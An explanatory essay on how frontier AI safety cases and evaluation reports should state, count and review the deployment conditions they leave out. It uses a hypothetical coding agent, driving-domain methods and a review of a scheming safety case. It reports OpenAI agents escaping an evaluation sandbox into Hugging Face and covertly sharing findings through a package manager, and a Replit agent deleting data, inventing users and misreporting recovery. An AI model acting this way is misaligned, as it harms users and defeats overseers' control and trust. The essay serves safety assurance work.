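# How safety cases and evaluation reports should handle deployment conditions they leave out

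## Why the conditions left out can decide whether a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in stated conditions of use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment for decades, and since 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. An evaluation report is narrower in scope and records how evaluators tested a system, what the system did, and what they think the results show.

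Safety cases and evaluation reports must both leave conditions out, because people use a general-purpose model for more things, in more settings, than anyone can examine one by one. They rely instead on assumptions, for example that the safeguards are running, that nobody has stolen the model, or that an agent has the same tools in use as it had in the test. Most of these assumptions are reasonable. But a conclusion reached under an assumption covers only the part of the deployment where the assumption holds, and whoever decides to release the system is responsible for the whole deployment.

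### Safety cases and evaluation reports

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The objectives define "safe enough". In the accompanying sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives. The burden of proof is on the developer, so reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until they find the arguments convincing. The evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy. The scope is the range of conditions under which the safety case is valid, including its assumptions and the uses the developer has ruled out.

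In that sketch, an evaluation report is one item of evidence, alongside a risk identification report, a consultation of experts and a forecast of later improvements to the model. It belongs there because it records what testers saw, which stays true whatever happens after release. Moving from "the agent did little harm in our tests" to "the agent will do little harm in use" requires an argument that use will resemble the tests, and that argument belongs in the safety case. But authors who end an evaluation report by calling the system safe to release have made a safety-case claim, and readers can hold them to the standard of a safety case.

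*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues trace their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. These accidents led critics to doubt the older practice of checking a product against design rules, because a company could follow every rule without thinking through the safety of its own system. Aviation and defence also adopted the method. Automated driving introduced explicit operating limits, called the "operational design domain", such as the roads, speeds and weather in which a vehicle may drive itself. The counterpart for an AI system is its operating conditions: the users, access, tools, safeguards, environment and period that a claim covers.

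The frontier AI proposals date from 2024 and include the work of Buhl and colleagues, a framework by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Cases*, and a set of sketches in which Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues criticize this literature for concentrating on the decision to deploy, whereas older industries maintain a safety case from early design to decommissioning. This matters particularly for omitted conditions, because a condition that was absent on the day of release can appear a month later.

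Developers now publish documents of roughly this kind. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The claim covers threats that come largely from the model's own actions and excludes threat models that depend on people deliberately causing harm. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its scaling policy covers catastrophic risk from its AI systems more generally, but only for a small number of risks that the company considers especially salient. OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier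 AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

### Assumptions, idealisations and excluded conditions

An assumption is a statement that the authors accept for the sake of the argument, whether or not it is true. One example is that nobody outside the company has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who has them can run a copy without the developer's safeguards. This assumption may well hold throughout a deployment.

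An idealisation is an assumption that people make, knowing it is not quite true, because it makes an argument or a test manageable. For example, if engineers update an agent's tools every week and testers freeze the set to make testing possible, "the agent has a fixed set of tools" is an idealisation. Such assumptions are legitimate, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes although it is strictly wrong, but plainly inadequate for calculating electron orbitals. The paper requires a model to predict the relevant features at the precision the problem needs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) singles out a narrower class called felicitous falsehoods, which are deliberately inaccurate representations that improve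 understanding by bringing out a structure the full truth would obscure.

An excluded condition is a state of the deployment that can occur but that the main argument or test does not cover, such as an hour when a monitoring service is down. An assumption is a statement an author wrote, and it often has a corresponding excluded condition. For example, the assumption that "the safeguards are switched on" excludes that hour of downtime.

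Idealisations and excluded conditions need to be assessed differently. The frozen toolset is an idealisation that differs a little from the real toolset in nearly every session, so the question is whether the difference would change the answer. Monitor failure is an excluded condition. The monitoring service works exactly as assumed in almost every session but fails completely in a few, so the question is how often it fails and how much harm follows. Showing that the assumption is "approximately true" is enough for the toolset but does little to establish safety for the monitor, because an assumption that holds 99.9% of the time is approximately true by any ordinary standard, and most of the harm may still occur in the remaining 0.1%.

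A short statement in a safety case can leave out important conditions. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its scaling policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of the security standard it then called ASL-3. A safety case that relied on that standard to claim "the weights are not stolen" would therefore have excluded theft by such insiders. "No further training" is another common assumption, and usually a doubtful one, because developers and customers keep improving a model after release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for this with a buffer that includes a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and it requires a new safety case once the model has used up the buffer.

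Testers commonly run an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep its actions away from the outside world, and then assume the isolation holds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while under evaluation, and OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Pre-deployment evaluations can also miss failures that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened when the company put a long-running model into limited internal use, and accepts that test conditions will never match actual use perfectly.

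### From "safe if" to "safe"

Showing that a system is safe if a deployment assumption holds does not show that the system is safe. The developer also needs to show that the assumption holds or, since few such assumptions hold without exception, how often it fails and what happens when it does. Clymer and colleagues have developers justify their deployment assumptions in a separate step, before they examine the model's behaviour. Developers might assume, for instance, that the weights are secure from human actors or that companies permitted to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. Outside auditors could check the security claim by attacking the developer's defences. This is sound advice, but anyone who has to keep a deployment's risk below a given level needs a failure rate, and a justification that stops at "the assumption is well supported" does not give one.

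Two quantities do the work. Exposure is the share of sessions, hours or years in which an excluded condition holds. The conditional harm rate is the probability of harm given that the condition holds. Every session falls either inside the scope of the argument or outside it, so:

risk = (in-scope share × in-scope harm rate) + (exposure × conditional harm rate)

With a single excluded condition, the in-scope share is 1 minus the exposure. The formula follows from the laws of probability, without any modelling choices. Evaluation reports normally give one of its quantities, the in-scope harm rate. A reader who treats that rate as the risk of the whole deployment implicitly assumes that harm is no more likely outside the scope than inside it, or that the exposure is too small to matter.

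Ord and colleagues use an identity of the same form for a different purpose, to assess how much a reported probability is worth once one allows for mistakes. In their version, A stands for "the argument is sound". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million. The total is just above that, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

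Accounting for omitted conditions can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. A coding agent that loses its connection to its tools is probably safer than usual, so leaving out such sessions makes the reported rate too high. But Ord and colleagues argue that the two directions are not equally likely when the reported probability is extremely low, since almost any other value is higher. Omitted conditions therefore matter most to developers who claim very low risk. If the in-scope rate is already 10%, a rare condition that adds a thousandth of a percentage point does not change any decision.

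### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to deploy a coding agent. Its risk budget, the total probability of harm it accepts for the deployment, is 2 serious harms per 100,000 sessions. The evaluation report gives an upper bound of 1 serious harm per 100,000 sessions under the conditions it covers, which is half the budget. The report also contains the assumption that the agent never has write access to a live system, meaning permission to change software or data that real users depend on.

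In fact the agent has such access in 1 session in 1,000, and serious harm follows in 1 of 20 of those sessions.

| Sessions | Share of all sessions | Harm rate within them | Harms per 100,000 sessions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without write access | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 (the bound) | about 1 |
| With write access | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| All | | | about 6 |

If the in-scope rate is at its bound, the true rate is about 6 in 100,000, which is six times the reported figure and three times the budget. A million sessions would then produce about 60 serious harms, 50 of them in the 1,000 sessions that the report left out.

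The bound of 1 in 100,000 is correct for the sessions it covers, but better work on those sessions would not bring the deployment within budget, because even if their rate were zero, the total would still be 5 in 100,000, two and a half times the budget. Running the same test for longer would not have given any warning either, because the test environment contains no live system for the agent to damage. This makes the example worse than the "black swans" that Clymer and colleagues discuss, which are rare inputs that evaluators happen not to sample but that are common enough to occur in deployment. More testing might find a black swan. A random sample of 1,000 real sessions would have about a 63% chance of including one with write access, but only about a 5% chance of including a harm that resulted from it.

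Whether it was wrong to leave the condition out depends on both its rarity and its severity. With the conditional harm rate still at 1 in 20, an exposure of 1 in 100,000 sessions would add only 0.05 harms per 100,000 sessions, and the omission would be harmless. The agent exceeds its budget once the exposure rises above roughly 1 session in 5,000. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers may assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine them. Here that gives a chance of about 101 in 100,000 that either the assumption fails or harm occurs even though it holds, which is fifty times the budget. Using this figure as a risk estimate would overstate the risk, because it counts every session with write access as a serious harm, although 19 out of 20 end without one.

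The company could truthfully reply that the report made no claim about sessions with write access. One question Barrett and colleagues would ask of a safety case is whether it "become[s] coherent only by narrowing the system boundary". This is a good question because an evaluator can improve the in-scope rate of almost any system by moving its worst sessions out of scope. The identity shows that this only moves the harm from those sessions from one term of the sum to the other, without changing the total.

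## Writing down the conditions a result depends on

A reader of the hypothetical company's evaluation report could tell that its result left out sessions with write access only if the evaluators wrote their conditions down clearly. The evaluators can check their wording by giving someone the conditions and the log of one session, then asking whether the result covers that session. If two careful readers could disagree, the wording is too loose.

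For an AI agent, the conditions worth stating concern the system version, scaffold, permissions, users, tools, safeguards, environment and duration. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its context, stores its memory and runs its commands. The table gives possible wordings for the hypothetical coding agent.

| Condition | Wording open to dispute | Wording that a session log can settle |
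|---|---|---|
| System version | The current model | The model and its system prompt have the same identifiers as in the test |
| Scaffold | The standard setup | The scaffold is the tested release, and its memory is empty at the start |
| Permissions | Limited access | No credential within the agent's reach allows changes to a live system |
| Users | Professional developers | The user has signed in through a business account |
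| Tools | Common developer tools | The agent can call only the tools on an attached list |
| Safeguards | Monitoring is in place | A monitor checks every command before it runs, and the session stops if the monitor does not answer |
| Environment | A development environment | The agent runs in an isolated container whose only outside connection is to a named package server |
| Duration | Normal use | The session is no longer than the longest one tested and starts before the claim expires |

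The condition "monitoring is in place" doesn't specify how much is reviewed or how soon. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI uses a model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. Both companies could truthfully say that they monitor their coding agents, but in both cases the review comes after the session is over. A safety argument that depends on someone stopping a harmful command cannot rely on such monitoring, so the condition has to state the delay as well as the coverage.

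Evaluators can also confuse what an agent has been told not to do with what it is unable to do. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells a case that Fortune reported. An investor building a prototype with the company Replit's coding agent set limits and wrote the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented four thousand users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. An evaluator who had listed "the user has forbidden destructive changes" as a condition would have had to count that session as within the tested conditions. Huang also points out that people approve an agent's operations one at a time, but the harm comes from the whole sequence. A session can therefore meet the condition "a person approves every command" and still end badly.

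### How automated driving states its conditions

Engineers of automated vehicles have worked on this problem for longer. The most widely used definition of an operational design domain comes from SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE, and refers to the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed, including restrictions of place, weather and time of day. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so that different engineering teams can read it differently. He separates three things that people often run together:

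- The operational domain is everything a vehicle could meet, described by attributes such as terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic.
- The operational design domain is the part of it in which engineers have designed one particular system to operate safely.
- The specification is the finite list of statements that marks out that part.

Two published standards, ISO 34503 and the British BSI PAS 1883, supply an organised list of attributes, usually called a taxonomy of the operational design domain. Shakeri argues that the name is wrong because the list describes the world in general, while the design domain belongs to one vehicle and changes whenever engineers change its sensors. Outside driving too, an industry can share a list of attributes, but each developer then has to state the values for its own system.

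In the formal version, every attribute has a set of possible values. If D₁ is the set of values for the first attribute, D₂ for the second, and so on, then:

operational domain = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Each element of this product is a combination of values, one for every attribute. A statement in the specification compares one attribute with one value and is either true or false at a given time and place. The vehicle is inside its design domain when all the statements are true at the same time.

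Shakeri's example is a system that may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. He writes this as three conditions: road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, and speed < 60 km/h. Even in this deliberately simple example, the formulas differ from the description in two ways. A car doing exactly 60 km/h meets the description but violates the speed condition. More seriously, someone may walk along a motorway even though pedestrians are banned. The formula replaces a rule about who may be on the road with a fact about who is there, and the car's safety depends on the fact. There is the same difference between "the agent is not authorised to write to live systems" and "the agent cannot write to live systems".

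A list of separate limits is often not enough. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides the design domain into a taxonomy (the parameters and their ranges) and an ontology (the relations between them). A car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed, so a speed and a radius that are each within range may be impossible or unsafe together. Similarly, broad read access for an agent might be acceptable in a short session and also in a session without internet access, but the evaluators might not have tested it in a long session with internet access.

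### What is harder for a general-purpose agent

Christensen and colleagues note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency already applies the operational design domain to any AI-based system. Applying it to a general-purpose agent is harder, partly because there is no agreed list of attributes to start from. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no standard way to list a frontier system's dependencies, or to record who is responsible where one company's component meets another's. Companies also reuse and fine-tune the same model across sectors, which blurs the line between a system's producer and its user. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system.

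One response is to derive the conditions from records of real operation. Christensen and colleagues argue that experts can write a good specification when they understand the system and its surroundings well, and that this becomes increasingly difficult as systems grow more complex. Their method treats each recorded state of operation as a point in a space of parameters. Every point known to belong to the design domain gets a score function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x, the method combines the scores from all N points:

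α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The state counts as inside if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose two recorded points give a new state scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and all other points are too far away to matter. The combined score α(x) is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. The engineers choose the threshold by setting aside some records that belong in the domain and deciding how many of these they will accept excluding by mistake. If a state they know is outside reaches the threshold, the method shrinks the functions around the nearby points until the state's score falls below it.

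The researchers tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and on one real aviation case. It seems well suited to altitude and speed, which vary continuously, so nearby values describe similar conditions. It is less suited to coding sessions, because a session with a live database credential can match its neighbours in length, programming language and number of files, and differ from them in a single setting. The company could add that setting as another parameter only if somebody had already realised that it mattered, and the method was meant to replace that expert judgement.

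Agents also change the environment that the conditions describe. Help Net Security reports that code, tests and documentation written by agents accumulate in a company's codebase, where the agent consults them for its next task and human reviewers use them to judge what looks normal. If the agent consistently overlooks a kind of error, the tests it writes won't catch that error either. A statement that the codebase is the one used in the evaluation could therefore be true in January and false by June, even if nobody changed a setting.

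A capable agent can do this within a single run. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had turned an internal package manager into a message board and used it to share discoveries across runs that the evaluators had meant to keep independent. The environment wording in the table above would not have excluded that message board, because it permits a single connection to a named package server and does not address this use of it.

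Safety engineers disagree with some AI researchers about how serious this difficulty is. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety assurance begins with a system boundary. The designer decides which parts of the world belong to the system, usually those under the designer's control, and treats the rest as environment. A boundary that is too small leaves out some risks the designer is responsible for, while one that is too large makes the designer answer for risks that nobody in the company can control. Long, a doctoral student who works among safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, argues that it is unclear how to use safety-assurance methods on advanced AI, or whether they work, because applying them immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these with agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents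 are and how they reason.

The Hugging Face break-in gives this argument some support. Autio asks whether "the agent" in that incident was the model's weights, one running instance, the model with its memory and tools, or the whole cluster of instances exchanging messages. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* addresses a similar question from a practical angle. It treats the unit of risk as the model together with its objective, prompts, memory, data, tools, credentials and the other agents it works with, because changing any of these can change the risk even when the model stays the same.

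A safety engineer can answer that writing down what a system can reach requires no theory of agency. Autio partly agrees, because he thinks the safety question is which boundary matters for evaluation and intervention, not which one contains the true agent. For the hypothetical coding agent, the company could put everything it controls inside the boundary, including the scaffold and the package server, and then list every outside system that the agent can change. This would be enough for most ordinary sessions, but not for one in which the agent finds a credential that nobody knew about. Long's doubt seems right here. If the agent can alter a condition, the condition depends partly on the agent's behaviour, and the company cannot estimate how often the condition fails by looking only at how customers configure their accounts. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* is more pessimistic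 and casts doubt on whether anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal verification. Claiming that serious harm is rarer than some stated rate requires less than a formal guarantee, but the people making the claim still need to know which sessions they are counting.

### The assumption register

Conditions are easier to check when they are listed in one place. An assumption register is a table with one row for each assumption, which states the assumption, the claims that depend on it, the evidence for it, what happens if it fails, who owns it and when it expires. Ziosi and colleagues recommend something similar for a risk register, the list of identified risks that many industries keep. They think it should also document the scope and assumptions under which people identified the risks, the methods they used, and each version of the list.

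Here is the row for "no live write access" in the hypothetical example, turned on its side so that it fits the page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | During a session, no credential that the agent holds, inherits from the user or can find allows it to change software or data that real users depend on |
| Claims that rest on it | Serious harm occurs in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions; the deployment stays within its budget of 2 in 100,000 |
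| Evidence | For the tests: the test environment contained no live system. For the deployment: the statement is false in 1 session in 1,000 |
| If it fails | Serious harm follows in 1 of 20 such sessions, which adds 5 harms per 100,000 sessions overall |
| Owner | The head of access control, who can also suspend the deployment |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, the tools or the way customers grant permissions; otherwise three months after the last check |

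Once the company has filled in the row and listed the dependent claims, it can easily see the conflict with the budget without rereading the whole safety case. It can still report the bound of 1 in 100,000 with its conditions attached, but it has to either withdraw the claim about the budget or remove the agent's write access.

In other deployments nobody will know the figures for failure, but a description of the worst plausible consequence is still useful. Two accidents with conventional software, neither involving any intent to cause harm, give an idea of what privileged access can lead to. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

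Naming an owner matters because a condition that everyone is responsible for tends to lapse. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three methods of hazard analysis to a coding agent at a generic frontier AI company, which the researchers reconstructed from public documents. They found that outsiders cannot always verify governance responsibilities from published frameworks. Help Net Security, apparently describing the same study, reports that the public record identifies no one responsible for keeping the access policy current. The record identifies a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that would later withdraw the model. Someone inside each company may well do these jobs. Still, the owner listed in the register needs the authority to act on a failed assumption as well as the duty to notice it, so the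 hypothetical head of access control can suspend the deployment.

Conditions need an expiry date because they erode through decisions that each look sensible. Exceptions to permission rules accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. A new model can also invalidate a row immediately, because the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behaviour until somebody updates them. An expiry date forces a new check even if no one has noticed a change. Detecting departures while the system is running is a separate task.

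### What an outside review found in Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety arguments. After reading the case independently, they analysed its scope and logic, built their own model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, and wrote counter-arguments. Their only contact with Google DeepMind was to clarify the main claim at the start and to invite comments on a draft near the end.

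Several of the reviewers' findings concern scope. The safety case applies to "internal deployment", but they could not tell which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. They also could not tell whether the phrase covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The difference matters because a mistake in Chrome could reach a large part of the world's internet users, while one in an experimental research script may waste a day's work. The published case did not contain a model of the system, so readers could not know whether the claim covered the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails.

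The case also left "severe harm" undefined. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that severe harms are incidents that significantly harm humanity, and that society should decide which ones qualify. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees on a threshold, the developer must say what scale of harm it means. For their own analysis, they counted losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. OpenAI's current threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. An accident that killed 60 people and did little damage to property would therefore count as severe for OpenAI but not for the reviewers, so "no severe harm" could mean different things in two safety cases.

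Google DeepMind's wider safety framework covers misuse, machine-learning research and development, and misalignment (the model's pursuit of unintended goals). The reviewers noticed that this leaves out combinations, such as a person with harmful aims using a scheming model. They were also unsure whether the framework covers harm from plain mistakes. Dividing risks into categories is a reasonable way to share out work, but somebody then has to be responsible for risks that fit two categories or none.

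The safety case left out the conditions under which it would stop being valid. Google DeepMind's safety framework tests for certain levels of ability, called critical capability levels. In the model card, its published description of the model, the company assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold for one of these levels, models developed before the next regular test will not reach that level either. Barrett and colleagues think this assumption is weak because some abilities that would undermine the safety case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful. The company is therefore working to strengthen abilities that its argument depends on models lacking. The reviewers wanted an explicit sub-argument about what observed behaviour would make the case invalid.

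These criticisms are fair to the published document, but they may not account for everything Google DeepMind knows. The reviewers could not see any unpublished engineering files, and they could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. The purpose matters because leaving the deployment vague does much more harm in a document that supports a release than in a research paper. The reviewers also praised the case for setting out its argument more openly than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, which allowed them to find the gaps.

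### What developers must disclose

Some of this is becoming a formal duty for companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories commit to basing decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to defining, assigning and documenting responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. The second commitment resembles the owner column of the register. The evaluation organisation METR has written a template for companies to adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code. It treats updates to a model report separately from the report's contents, and so allows for changes in the conditions behind a result.

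OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the most relevant text on expiry and also serves as the company's public summary of its safety framework under the Code. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Barrett and colleagues found something very close to this missing in Google DeepMind's case. OpenAI presents the framework as an explanation of how it fulfils its regulatory obligations, so it apparently regards listing these conditions as part of compliance. But it does not commit to publishing the list, and if the list stays internal, a customer cannot check a session against it.

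Help Net Security reports that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer that has never defined "internal use" will struggle to show that its assessment is complete.

An evaluation report should also state which scaffold the testers used and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because better scaffolds and prompting can reveal more. A result such as "the model could not complete the attack" therefore applies to one scaffold and one level of effort, and readers need to know both to judge whether it holds for a customer with a better scaffold.

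The hypothetical company might have written: "Testing shows that the agent is safe for software development, with serious harm in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions." A customer who connects the agent to a production database would have no reason to think the number does not apply. A better version adds only a few sentences: "In sessions that meet the listed conditions, the agent causes serious harm in at most 1 in 100,000. We did not test sessions in which the agent can change a live system. These make up about 1 in 1,000 customer sessions, and this result does not apply to them. The result lapses if the model, scaffold or tools change." The exclusion belongs next to the number, because people who copy the number into a summary rarely include exclusions listed in an appendix.

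## Finding the conditions nobody listed

An assumption register contains only the assumptions somebody thought to write down. The hypothetical company can count its sessions with write access to a live system because an evaluator had written down the assumption that sessions would not have it. Without that entry, the deployment would still produce 5 extra serious harms per 100,000 sessions, but nobody would know where to look for them.

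Safety engineers search for unlisted conditions in several ways, which differ mainly in their starting point. A search can start from a written assumption, a known weakness, a diagram of who controls what, the safety argument itself, the experience of another field, or records of real use. The starting point also largely determines what the search will miss.

### Guidewords and triggering conditions

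Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team takes one section of a plant at a time, states what should happen there, and combines that statement with a fixed list of guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". If a pipe should carry coolant into a reactor, "reverse" leads the team to ask what could make the coolant flow back out. For each realistic deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The guidewords are deliberately crude so that people consider deviations they would otherwise skip as too silly to mention.

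An assumption in a safety case can replace the plant section, since it also states what should be true. Here is a short review of the assumption "the agent has no live write access" in the hypothetical deployment.

| Guideword | Deviation | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| More | The agent has more access than its own settings show | An administrator starts the session, and the agent inherits all of the administrator's permissions |
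| Less | The agent sees less of the live system than it needs to | It writes a database change from an outdated copy, and a developer applies the change to the live database |
| Other than | The agent changes something other than a live system, and the change reaches one anyway | It merges code into a branch that a release pipeline installs automatically |
| Too late | The company withdraws access after it has become dangerous | A team opens a test system to real users while a long session is still running on it |

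The deviations under "more" and "too late" make the assumption false, and the company may already have counted such sessions in its figure of 1 in 1,000. Those under "less" and "other than" are more serious because the agent's work damages data that real users depend on even though the agent never holds a credential for a live system, so the statement in the register stays true. The company would have to widen the statement to cover changes that reach a live system through a person or a pipeline, and then recount the sessions.

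*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejects HAZOP for its own analysis of a coding agent, on the grounds that the method assumes well-defined process steps with a clear design intent and does not suit adversarial situations. A carefully worded assumption supplies the clear intent, but the objection about adversaries still holds because a guideword pass treats each deviation as an accident. The pass also examines one assumption at a time, so it tends to miss harmful combinations, and it cannot start from an assumption that nobody has written down.

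ISO 21448, the automotive standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without anything breaking. A camera that works as designed may still fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is then a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. To find these conditions, engineers take each known weakness and ask which circumstances would expose it. They also go through the circumstances in the operating conditions and ask which weakness each might expose. They test the pairs that look dangerous, and they drive in varied traffic to find triggers they didn't predict.

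The same search works for an agent when someone already knows of a weakness. OpenAI, for example, found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An analyst at the hypothetical company could ask which sessions would expose this weakness, and would soon identify those in which a user forbids changes to the database at the start and the agent reaches the database many hours later. The company can count such sessions in its logs. But the search depends on having a good list of weaknesses, which developers of language models have to rebuild with every new version.

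### Tracing who controls what

In many older kinds of hazard analysis, analysts go through the parts of a system and work out how each could fail. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such methods suit hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they result from the design and can be removed only by changing it.

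System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of parts. It has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses that nobody would accept, and the states of the system, called hazards, that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who can direct whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe: if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when it is unnecessary, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
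4. They trace the reasons why each unsafe action might occur. The results are called loss scenarios.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies timing and duration as the hardest problems for AI, because people and AI systems can act at such different speeds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* models an example company that has an internal coding agent, with three controllers above the codebase: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent itself. One of the eight hazards it lists is a mismatch between the safeguards and the abilities of the deployed model. One of the control actions is the safety team's order to shut down an instance of the agent, which becomes unsafe if it arrives after the agent has done the damage. The order could be late because the team sees the problem but takes too long to get a decision,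 or because the warning is waiting in a queue.

In both scenarios, the monitor works and staff can stop a session, but the order to stop comes too late. STPA is good at finding conditions such as a limit on this delay, because they concern how two working parts interact.

The same researchers also used the functional resonance analysis method, in which analysts ask how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to harm, and identified a possible problem with code review. A reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and so tends to check whether the code does what the agent says instead of judging it independently. The researchers expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. If they are right, "a person reviews every change" can be true in every session while the review catches much less than the evaluators assumed. This is a hypothesis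 for a developer to test, because the researchers relied on public documents and the method calls for watching people at work.

Both analyses depend heavily on who does them. The researchers expect that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, and they call their results exploratory. They also warn that using a language model to propose loss scenarios may have skewed which ones they considered. A relation that nobody draws in the diagram, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents made out of a package manager, will not appear among the hazards.

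### Searching the argument for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the requirement that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that the drone may encounter unexpected turbulence higher up. Analysts look for defeaters by going through the safety case's argument claim by claim and asking how each claim could be wrong.

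In eliminative argumentation, people writing a safety case record each doubt in the case itself, next to the claim it threatens. They then try to remove each doubt with evidence or a design change, and become more confident as they succeed. Any doubts they cannot remove stay visible as residual risks. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) divides a useful doubt, or "defeater", into what is wrong, where in the argument it applies, and why it matters. For the hypothetical coding agent, a defeater could state that the agent may find a forgotten password in a customer's files (what), that this undermines the claim that it cannot reach a live system (where), and that the evaluation could not have revealed the problem because the test files contained no real passwords (why).

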